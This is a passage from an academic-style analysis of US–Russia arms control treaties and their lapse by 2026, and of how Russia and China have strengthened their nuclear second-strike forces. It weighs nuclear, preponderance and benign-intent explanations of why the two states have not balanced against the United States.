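Both governments may have thought their weapons were good enough. Safranchuk recalls a popular argument in Russia in the 1990s that the United States would have treated the country much more harshly if it had not had nuclear weapons. Russian experts who rejected the 2006 model worried that the United States might achieve primacy later but did not believe it already had. If Russian and Chinese leaders agreed, a weaker form of the nuclear explanation still holds, in which a deterrent only has to leave the attacker in doubt.

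Sauer's interpretation is closer to the benign-intent explanation. He argues that Russia and China neither feared an American nuclear strike nor balanced against the United States because they did not think it wanted to expand at the expense of other great powers. On this view, the condition of their arsenals hardly mattered. Russia's handling of its mobile missiles gives Sauer some support. Russia left most of them in their garrisons, and Blair and Chen attribute this mainly to a belief that a surprise attack in peacetime was completely implausible.

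But Russia still relied on those missiles, since it was counting on being able to send them out in a crisis. In 2006 Vladimir Putin complained about American weapons that could threaten Russia's arsenal and promised to spend more on defence, so he was evidently unwilling to depend on American goodwill for long.

An alliance would also have been a poor way to strengthen a weak deterrent. Suppose the United States had a 78 percent chance of disarming Russia completely and an 83 percent chance of disarming China. If Russia and China had promised to retaliate for each other, the United States would have had to disarm both, and its chance of success would have fallen to about 65 percent. Russia could have strengthened its deterrent much more by sending a few extra submarines to sea, without having to trust China.

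China would have gained more than Russia from a mutual promise of nuclear retaliation, because Russia had thousands of warheads and China had very few that could reach the United States. But a Russian government would have had to risk the destruction of Moscow to avenge an attack on Beijing, and Chinese leaders had little reason to believe that it would. The absence of an alliance is therefore weak evidence that either country felt secure. Even a frightened government would probably have protected its own missiles first. China was in no hurry to do so, which is better evidence of how safe it felt.

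## Arms control treaties and mutual survivability, 1972 to 2026

A country can make its nuclear forces harder to destroy by sending submarines to sea or missile trucks into the forest. Treaties can also protect these forces by limiting what an attacker has. The United States signed a series of such treaties from 1972, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits either country's long-range nuclear weapons.

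### How a limit protects a second strike

In his foreword to Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls the origins of arms control theory, which he helped develop around 1960. He and his colleagues thought the worst feature of nuclear weapons was the advantage they might give to whichever side started a war. They wanted arms control to reduce that advantage, and they considered smaller arsenals useful only if they helped do so.

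In the earlier example, an attacker fired 200 warheads, each 80 percent effective, at 100 missile launchers, and on average 4 launchers survived. If a treaty caps the attacker at 100 warheads, it can fire only one at each launcher, and on average 20 survive. Missiles fired from the surviving launchers then have to get past the attacker's missile defences.

| Attacker's warheads | Missiles that survive, on average | Missiles that get past a defence able to stop 10 | Missiles that get past a defence able to stop 30 |
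|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Both limits are necessary in this example. If the treaty limits only warheads, the larger defence stops all 20 surviving missiles. If it limits only defences, the attacker destroys so many missiles on the ground that even the smaller defence can stop the rest. With both limits, about 10 missiles get through.

A treaty's effect also depends on what it counts. The 1972 interim agreement from the SALT I talks froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile. A missile with ten warheads can attack five silos with two warheads each. It is also a tempting target because an enemy can destroy all ten warheads by hitting one silo.

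The third way a treaty can help is by letting each side count the other's weapons. A government that does not know how many warheads its rival has may assume the worst and build more of its own. Inspections reduce this uncertainty, but declaring where missiles are based also helps an enemy target them. Declaring silos reveals little, since satellites can see them anyway. For missiles carried on trucks, the treaties required Russia to declare the bases but not the places where the trucks would hide in a crisis.

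### What each agreement limited

| Agreement | In force | Main limits on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, reduced to one site by a 1974 protocol |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers |
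| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in total |

Schelling credits Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, with persuading the Soviets that missile defences complement a first strike. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being struck first. Persuading the Soviets took time. When McNamara made the argument at a 1967 summit, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack was not.

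The ABM Treaty banned any defence of a whole country and banned testing interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. Large radars take years to build, so each side could expect to notice cheating long before a national defence was ready. In the 1980s, for example, American satellites photographed a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

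START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals deeply. Under its counting rules, each side had more than 10,000 warheads in 1990. The treaty did most for American survivability by halving the number of the largest Soviet missiles, which carried ten warheads each. The Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, enough to aim three warheads at each of the 1,000 American silos, and the cut left about one and a half per silo. START I also provided for a dozen kinds of inspection, and American inspectors kept a permanent watch on the factory at Votkinsk that made the Soviet Union's mobile missiles.

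START I did less to help Russia's nuclear forces survive a first strike. It allowed the United States 6,000 warheads and was still in force in 2006, when Lieber and Press modelled a first strike that used 2,890. A follow-on treaty, START II, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, but it never took effect.

Of the five agreements, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 did the least to protect either side's forces. It limited each side to 2,200 warheads, too few for the modelled attack, but each could store the warheads it removed and refit them later. The treaty had no inspections of its own, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

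New START was much stricter. With 1,550 warheads, the United States could have aimed fewer than two at each of the 799 Russian targets in the 2006 model, down from 3.6, and would have had none left to deter anyone else. The actual number of warheads was somewhat higher, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. The two governments also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles or bombers between bases.

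The INF Treaty of 1987 did more to protect command posts than to protect missiles. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit targets in the western Soviet Union about ten minutes after launch, and Soviet leaders feared that these missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation. The United States said the missiles could not reach Moscow. The treaty removed the danger by abolishing the whole class of weapon, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

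### China's position outside the treaties

None of these limits applied to China. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific testified that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the INF Treaty if China had been a party. But China also had no right under these treaties to object if the United States built more weapons or better defences.

China nevertheless gained from the ABM Treaty's limits on American defences. In 1967 McNamara had announced a thin national missile defence against a Chinese attack. The treaty ruled such a system out, although the United States signed it mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. A country with a small arsenal gains the most from a ban on defences, because interceptors could stop a larger share of its missiles.

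For the same reason, China had the most to fear when the ban ended. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, built to stop a North Korean attack. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, which would make almost no difference to a full Russian attack. But a first strike on the 18 Chinese missiles of 2006 would probably have left fewer than 11 of them.

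### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. He said the treaty stopped it from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states", and that Russia was no longer an enemy. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II.

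Missile defence in Europe caused a longer quarrel. In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, and said they were meant to counter Iranian missiles. Russia replied that the system could grow and might eventually be used against Russian missiles. President Obama replaced the plan in 2009 with smaller interceptors, first on ships and then at bases in Romania and Poland, and in 2013 he cancelled the version meant to stop intercontinental missiles. Russia was not satisfied and wanted a legal guarantee that the system would never be aimed at its forces, which the United States refused to give.

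The American missile defence bases in Europe were also part of the dispute that ended the INF Treaty. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729, and NATO supported the charge. Russia said the missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and claimed in turn that the launchers in Romania could fire American cruise missiles. The first Trump administration withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019, giving the Russian missile as its legal reason, though officials also complained that China was free to build such weapons. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test lent some support to the Russian complaint, though the Pentagon said the launchers in Europe were configured differently.

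New START broke down in stages. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He argued that the United States could not seek Russia's defeat in Ukraine and also expect to inspect Russian nuclear bases, some of which Ukrainian drones had attacked. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits.

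The following month Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, Associated Press). It soon clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in return. In June the Biden administration offered unconditional talks on what should replace the treaty (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*), but Russia would not separate the subject from the war in Ukraine.

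In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The department could have been more confident in its assessment if inspections at Russian bases had not ended.

### After New START

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump eventually turned the offer down. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for nuclear limits, wrote in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the administration let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

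Two days after New START expired, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Those six months ended in August without formal negotiations. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

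Russia blames the United States for the lapse of New START. Its ambassador in Geneva told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that Washington wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). He probably meant uploading, taking warheads out of storage and fitting them to missiles that carry fewer than they could. The United States kept many such missiles under the treaty. Before it expired, independent analysts estimated that each country could roughly double its deployed warheads this way. Uploading warheads to submarine missiles would take months, and land-based missiles would take longer.

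Kyle Balzer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in October that the administration would be right to upload warheads (*A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, 2026). There was little sign of a rapid American build-up before then. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) put the number of American warheads ready for prompt use at about 1,800 in August, including bombs for tactical aircraft. Estimates from the treaty's last years were about the same.

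Whether the United States puts more warheads on its existing missiles depends partly on what it wants its weapons to do. Its plans have long called for "damage limitation", which combines strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces with missile defence and requires more warheads whenever a rival adds missiles. The Pentagon may now give damage limitation less weight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, who is leading the review and co-edited the book with Schelling's foreword, said in August that with nuclear weapons on both sides, neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate".

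If the review abandons damage limitation, the United States will have much less reason to exceed the old limits. But some members of Congress and officials want a larger force specifically for damage limitation, and the review also favours more short-range nuclear weapons for regional wars. The Arms Control Association welcomes abandoning damage limitation but thinks adding short-range weapons would make nuclear war more likely.

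At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. The Arms Control Association pointed out that these three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022 and been holding nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. It wants all five to freeze the size of their forces first.

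China remains the main obstacle to the treaty that Trump wants. It has always refused three-way reductions, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that this disparity gives China less reason to accept limits. Equal limits at the New START level would not restrict China's arsenal of about 600 warheads for years, and limits at today's levels would bind China by treaty to a smaller arsenal than those of the United States and Russia.

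### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, since named Golden Dome, against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". Earlier administrations had said their defences were too small to affect Russia or China. The ABM Treaty had banned nationwide defences of this kind.

The programme is more modest so far. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September that the first stage would protect against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to finish that stage by 2028, mostly by linking systems it already has. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on new technology. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that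 a system that fulfils the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles shortly after launch. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests should start in 2027. The full system could require thousands of interceptors, according to Scoles in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most are over the wrong region at any given moment, and a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes.

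*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society panel's estimate that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile would require at least 1,600 interceptors. Wilkins multiplies this by about 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors, an impossible number.

That calculation is for stopping a full attack. If a first strike left an enemy with only four missiles, about 6,400 interceptors might be enough to stop them. The interceptors would still be very expensive, and the enemy could shoot some down first, but Russian and Chinese planners cannot dismiss a system of that size as easily as one with a million interceptors. The danger is greatest for a country whose missiles are already vulnerable on the ground.

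Funding may settle the matter sooner. The administration requested another $18 billion through a bill that needed only Republican votes, but the Senate's Republican leader said in September that the bill was unlikely to pass. Republicans then lost control of Congress in November's elections. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the programme's head warned it would probably end without the extra funding.

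### Did the treaties make anyone secure?

The forces that protected each superpower mostly came before the treaties, and both countries began protecting their weapons without a treaty requiring it. After 1957, according to Schelling, the United States kept some bombers in the air at all times, retired missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put new ones in scattered silos and on submarines. McNamara told the Senate he was glad the Soviets were protecting their missiles too, since they would consider attacking only if they feared losing their own weapons to an American attack.

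The historian Francis Gavin doubts that arms control had much influence on the rivalry between the superpowers. He argues in *Beyond Deterrence* that relations had begun to improve before the 1972 agreements, and that the agreements did not stop hostility from returning later in the decade. The treaties also left both sides free to improve the accuracy of their missiles, which made silos easier to destroy.

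The ABM Treaty is the strongest evidence that arms control treaties helped preserve mutual survivability. A country can hide its own submarines, but it cannot stop its rival from building missile defences. Without a ban, it has to add missiles and decoys to get through them. The Soviet Union could have done this, probably for less than the United States would have spent on interceptors, so the treaty mainly saved the superpowers money and reduced uncertainty. China had so few missiles that it depended much more on the treaty's limits.

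Even so, technology and cost seem to have restrained the United States as much as the treaty did. It closed its one permitted missile defense site, in North Dakota, in 1976, after a few months of full operation. In the fifteen years after it left the treaty, it built only 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles. These limits are easier to see now than in 2002, when nobody in Moscow or Beijing could know how large a defense the United States would build.

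Putin responded calmly when the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which suggests that Russia's sense of security did not depend mainly on treaties. He may have trusted Russia's missiles more, or not expected an American attack. START I's inspections ended in December 2009, and neither country could inspect the other's missiles for the fourteen months until New START took effect. Relations were improving at the time, and the gap had little effect. Russia reacted more angrily to later losses, and Putin has cited the end of the ABM Treaty to justify new weapons, but by then the two countries were already quarrelling over Ukraine and much else.

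A party could also leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice and New START on three, while a missile submarine takes years to build. A government that wanted to be safe without allies therefore needed forces that could survive an attack even if the treaty ended. Russia had such forces, or could have had them by putting more of its missiles and submarines on patrol. China had fewer ways to compensate if the United States abandoned its restraint, and no agreement entitled it to advance notice.

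## How Russia and China responded to doubts about their deterrents

After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia and China could no longer count on any limit to American missile defences. American missiles were also becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. The two countries could strengthen their own nuclear forces (internal balancing), promise to defend each other (external balancing), protest, negotiate or do nothing. Their choices since then are the best available evidence of how nuclear states behave when they doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. But Russia was also in dispute with the United States over Ukraine, and China over Taiwan, so the effect of those doubts is hard to isolate.

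### Putin's 2018 speech

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin devoted much of his annual address to new nuclear weapons. He said the American missile defence system was spreading from Alaska and California to Europe, Asia and ships at sea. He argued that if Russia did nothing, its arsenal would eventually become worthless because the United States could shoot down every missile. According to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, he presented the weapons as Russia's answer to the end of the ABM Treaty, after protests and warnings had failed.

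Putin described six weapons, which Cooper lists in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*: a heavy missile (Sarmat), a nuclear-powered cruise missile (now called Burevestnik), an underwater drone (Poseidon), an air-launched missile, a hypersonic glider (Avangard) and a laser of unspecified purpose. The cruise missile, drone and glider are the most unusual ways of getting a warhead past American defences.

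Fear of missile defence was probably not Putin's only motive. Russia's presidential election was less than three weeks away, and Coalson and Schreck note in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* (2018) that he greeted the citizens of Russia before the officials in the hall. He also complained that other countries had ignored Russia. "Nobody wanted to talk to us. Now listen to us," he said, as translated in WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted* (2018). A government that cared only about retaliation would have had less reason to show videos of its secret weapons, although a deterrent works only if the adversary knows about it.

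### Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon

A long-range missile carries Avangard into space and releases it. An ordinary warhead follows a predictable arc through space, where American interceptors would try to hit it. Avangard drops back into the upper atmosphere much earlier, below the height at which those interceptors work, and can change course on its way to the target. Putin claimed that the system flies at 20 times the speed of sound, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Russia put the first Avangards on duty in December 2019, and independent analysts estimated in 2025 that it had about a dozen.

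The Burevestnik missile carries a small nuclear reactor, so it does not run out of fuel. Putin said it could fly low, follow an unpredictable route and stay in the air almost indefinitely, and so get round American defences. In August 2019 an explosion that American officials linked to the missile killed five Russian nuclear specialists. When Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, many Western experts were sceptical (the Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023)). In October 2025 Russia's top general reported a flight of 14,000 kilometres that lasted about 15 hours.

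Russia may have been preparing another test of its Burevestnik cruise missile in August 2026. Both of the aircraft it uses to track missile tests had flown to the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). The missile is therefore still in testing.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo more than 20 metres long that a submarine would launch across an ocean to destroy a coastal city. Missile defences cannot intercept it because it travels underwater. Putin claimed that a test in late October 2025 was the first in which a submarine launched the torpedo and its reactor then started and ran.

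The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine built to carry Poseidon torpedoes in regular service, began sea trials on 17 August 2026, six years after it was due to join the navy. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that it can carry six of the torpedoes and that a second submarine is under construction. Experts expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

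Burevestnik and Poseidon are too slow for a surprise attack on American missiles, which could be in the air within minutes. Burevestnik averaged a little over 900 kilometres an hour in the 2025 test, about as fast as an airliner. Poseidon has a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a top speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, so it would take three or four days to travel that far. Both are much better suited to retaliation, and Nilsen calls Poseidon a second-strike weapon.

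These weapons are better at getting through American defences than at surviving a first strike. Avangard sits in a silo, so an accurate warhead can destroy it as easily as an older missile in a silo. In 2024 American researchers identified a probable Burevestnik base with fixed launch positions, which are also easy to target. Poseidon is harder to destroy while its submarine is at sea, but Russia has only one submarine of the new class afloat.

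Russia's ordinary nuclear programmes did more to help its forces survive. It replaced Soviet truck-mounted missiles with the newer Yars, built radars to fill the gaps in its warning network and began launching new warning satellites in 2015. Its navy received its eighth Borei-class missile submarine in July 2025. These programmes addressed the weaknesses that Lieber and Press described in 2006.

All of this was internal balancing, though missile defence explains only part of it. Much of the Soviet equipment was wearing out, and Russia would have had to replace it even if the ABM Treaty had survived. The new weapons were also a hedge against much larger defences than the United States had yet built.

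### China's silo fields

China began from a much weaker position than Russia and has changed its forces more. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in its northern deserts. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. China is also adding 30 silos to the 18 it had for its older liquid-fuelled missiles. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles.

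The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would generally have to target each one separately. They are also too far inland for the American conventional cruise missiles that Ryan Snyder considered a threat to silos.

It is unclear how many of the silos contain missiles. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, has not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, but the Pentagon may have other sources. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. Satellite images then showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs.

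Empty silos can protect full ones. The table is based on the same assumptions as the earlier Chinese example: the United States fires two warheads at each target, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying it.

| Chinese missiles under attack | American warheads needed | Missiles that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 at known sites, as in 2006 | 36 | 0.2 | 83% |
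| 100 in silos known to be loaded | 200 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 hidden among 320 silos | 640 | 1 | 37% |
| 320, one in every silo | 640 | 3.2 | 4% |

If China hides 100 missiles among 320 silos, the United States needs more than three times as many warheads to attack them. Attacking all 320 silos would take 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the number New START allowed, and would leave fewer to deter Russia.

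But silos alone would not give China a reliable second strike. Even if every silo held a missile, only about three would survive on average, far fewer than the 11 or so that American interceptors could engage. China would also need missiles that the United States could not find, or a way to fire the ones in silos before American warheads arrived, and it has worked on both.

China's warhead total has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. American projections have been far too high before. Kristensen and colleagues recall that a 1984 intelligence study projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times the number it had even in 2019. The Pentagon reported that production slowed in 2025.

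### Submarines, aircraft and launch on warning

In September 2025 China paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, including the JL-1, a ballistic missile carried by bombers. The Pentagon believes that Chinese submarines now carry the JL-3, which has a longer range than the older JL-2. In July 2026 China tested a JL-2 over more than 7,200 kilometres, far enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii from Chinese waters but not the rest of the United States. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the submarines are still a weak part of the force. China's mobile land-based missiles are more likely to survive an attack because China can disperse them among tunnels in remote mountains.

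China could also avoid losing the missiles in its silos by adopting launch on warning, which Chinese military writers call "early warning counterstrike". A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science described how China could fire back after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. This would be compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because the enemy would already have launched its own. The 2020 edition left out the passage but called for high readiness and a rapid response.

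China now has much of the equipment it would need to launch on warning. It has several large warning radars, and the Pentagon counted five probable warning satellites in early 2025. In December 2024 China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In a 2021 exercise, a commander whose unit would be "killed" in five minutes ordered it to fire on the spot instead of moving away. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, concludes from evidence like this that China is probably adopting launch on warning.

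Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious and think the same preparations could be meant to let China disperse its missiles in a crisis and fire them quickly, not necessarily on warning. China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, and it cannot retaliate within minutes using missiles that have no warheads. Chinese leaders may also be reluctant to give the missile force more warheads in peacetime after its several corruption scandals.

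There is therefore good evidence that China is building the ability to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence that it would make this its routine practice. Launching on warning would help solve the problem with the silos, since 50 missiles fired in time would be far more than present American defences could stop. It would also leave Chinese leaders only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. They could mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one and start a nuclear war.

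### Survival, Taiwan or status?

Zhang argues that China is building mainly to protect its ability to retaliate. He says China has always sized its arsenal against the country its leaders saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It could do almost nothing against the United States, but the two countries were then near-allies. Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main enemy after 2011 and settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016. They worried mainly that an American first strike and missile defences could together disarm China.

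If this account is right, China's small arsenal in the 1990s and 2000s supports the nuclear explanation less than it first appears to. China may have left its missiles exposed because it did not expect an American attack, rather than because it trusted 18 missiles to deter one, which would be closer to the benign-intent explanation. However, 2011 seems late, since China was already developing weapons to use against American aircraft carriers after the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. Chinese leaders may have expected a limited war with the United States over Taiwan long before they worried about a disarming nuclear strike.

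A second explanation is that China wants more freedom to fight a conventional war. Cheng cites the analyst Gerald Brown, who argues that China's new forces are meant to discourage other countries from intervening if it attacks Taiwan. China would then be using the stability-instability paradox as a strategy near Taiwan, where its conventional forces are strongest.

Long-range missiles in silos fit both explanations, because China needs a secure second strike in either case. Short-range nuclear weapons would be better evidence of plans for a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with a yield below 10 kilotons (less than the Hiroshima bomb), which could arm its regional missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China assigns only about 100 warheads to regional missiles and more than 400 to long-range ones, so it has so far given priority to being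 able to hit the United States.

Status is the third explanation. Xi Jinping wants a "world-class" military, and a great power might want an arsenal to match. Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), questioned whether China still sought only a stable nuclear relationship with the United States. Cheng reports Zhao's view that Chinese leaders are both insecure and ambitious, and that Xi's narrowing circle of loyal advisers has made rapid expansion easier.

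The 2025 parade is consistent with a desire for status, but the Chinese government has said almost nothing about the silo fields, and a country building missiles for prestige would normally want credit for them. China also shows no sign yet of trying to match the American arsenal. Even the highest Pentagon projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American total.

Survivability is the best supported of the three explanations, though it does not rule out the other two. If survivability is the main reason, the size of China's arsenal should depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds, as Zhang expects. If status is the main reason, China should keep expanding even if the United States limits those weapons. The recent slowdown in warhead production does not show which explanation is right, because it has been too short and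 corruption in the missile force might explain it.

Whatever the motive, China's nuclear buildup was also internal balancing. Monteiro's theory implies that a state whose deterrent is in doubt will try to restore its security, and China did so by building nuclear forces rather than a global military.

### Cooperation between Russia and China

In October 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks, which only Russia and the United States then had. This is the closest the two countries have come to external balancing, because earlier warning could help China launch its missiles before an attack destroyed them. But the known help was limited. Russian press reports described a software contract worth about $60 million, and China built its own radars and satellites.

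Russia could do more for China by sharing its radar data. American land-based missiles fired at China would fly over the Arctic and Russia, so Russian radars could detect them before Chinese ones did. By the end of 2025 neither government had announced that it shared such data in real time, though the two do notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a 2009 agreement that they extended in 2020. If Russia did share the data, China would have to trust it in a decision that might take only a few minutes.

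Russia has also supplied enriched uranium fuel for a new type of Chinese reactor that could produce plutonium for warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use. Zhang thinks a shortage of warhead material limits the build-up less than many people assume, so the fuel may matter less than American officials fear.

Russia and China cooperate most visibly in the air. Their bombers first patrolled together in July 2019, over the seas near Japan and South Korea, and had done so ten times by December 2025. In July 2024 they flew near Alaska. The patrols give the crews practice and send a political message to the United States and its allies, but they do little for either country's second-strike capability, because bombers waiting at their bases remain easy to destroy.

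In Moscow in May 2025, Xi and Putin signed a joint statement on strategic stability. They condemned Golden Dome and American weapons that could destroy missiles before launch, so both governments were clearly worried about their ability to retaliate. They promised to coordinate their policies, but neither promised to fight if the United States attacked the other. Pape called this kind of diplomacy soft balancing.

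Russia and China's main treaty, signed in 2001, requires only that they consult each other if one of them faces a threat of aggression. Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea goes much further by committing the two countries to mutual defence. Putin warned in 2018 that Russia would respond to a nuclear attack on its allies, but Russia and China have repeatedly said that they are not a military alliance. In November 2026 Xi and Putin issued the Shenzhen declaration on nuclear war jointly with the American president, which would be an unusual step for countries forming an alliance against the United States.

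China may even be building its new missile silos partly in response to Russia. Kristensen and colleagues list improvements to the Russian, American and Indian arsenals among the likely reasons for them. A Chinese missile that can reach the United States can also reach Moscow. The two countries have been on good terms for three decades, but they fought over their border in 1969, and each would lose some independence by relying on the other's nuclear weapons.

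Both countries therefore put nearly all their effort into forces they could control themselves. Their cooperation helped a little, mostly with early warning, and required little of either. This fits Waltz's argument that nuclear arsenals do not add up as armies do. It also fits the simpler explanation that Russia and China do not trust each other enough to form an alliance.

Russia and China also had plenty of time. Russia took twelve years from starting construction of the submarine *Khabarovsk* to its first sea trial. China decided to build a larger force about a decade ago, and its silo fields are still unfinished. The United States did not attack either country in the meantime, so both could rebuild slowly and without allies. They might seek allies if a new American weapon threatened their forces within a year or two, because neither could build enough submarines or silos that quickly.

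## Testing the nuclear explanation against American strength and benign intentions

When Russia and China came to doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike, they built more weapons of their own and did not promise to defend each other. The nuclear explanation can account for this, but they might have behaved the same way if they were too weak to challenge the United States or did not expect it to attack. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where they predict different things.

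### Strength and intentions as explanations

The preponderance explanation holds that the United States is too strong for other major powers to balance against. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American disengagement from the world. He and Stephen Brooks developed the argument in *World out of Balance* (2008). Simms's *Introduction* (2011) to a journal symposium on the book quotes their conclusion that balancing "is and will long remain prohibitively costly for the other major powers".

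The benign-intent explanation draws on the argument of Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than against power itself. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive aims. Lieber and Alexander applied this reasoning to American strategy after the attacks of September 2001, which they called ambitious but selective because it targeted terrorists and a few states that were seeking nuclear weapons. They argued that other major powers either wanted the strategy to succeed or understood that they were not its targets. The word "benign" slightly overstates this explanation, since a government can dislike American policy and still expect no harm from it.

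| | Nuclear explanation | Preponderance explanation | Benign-intent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
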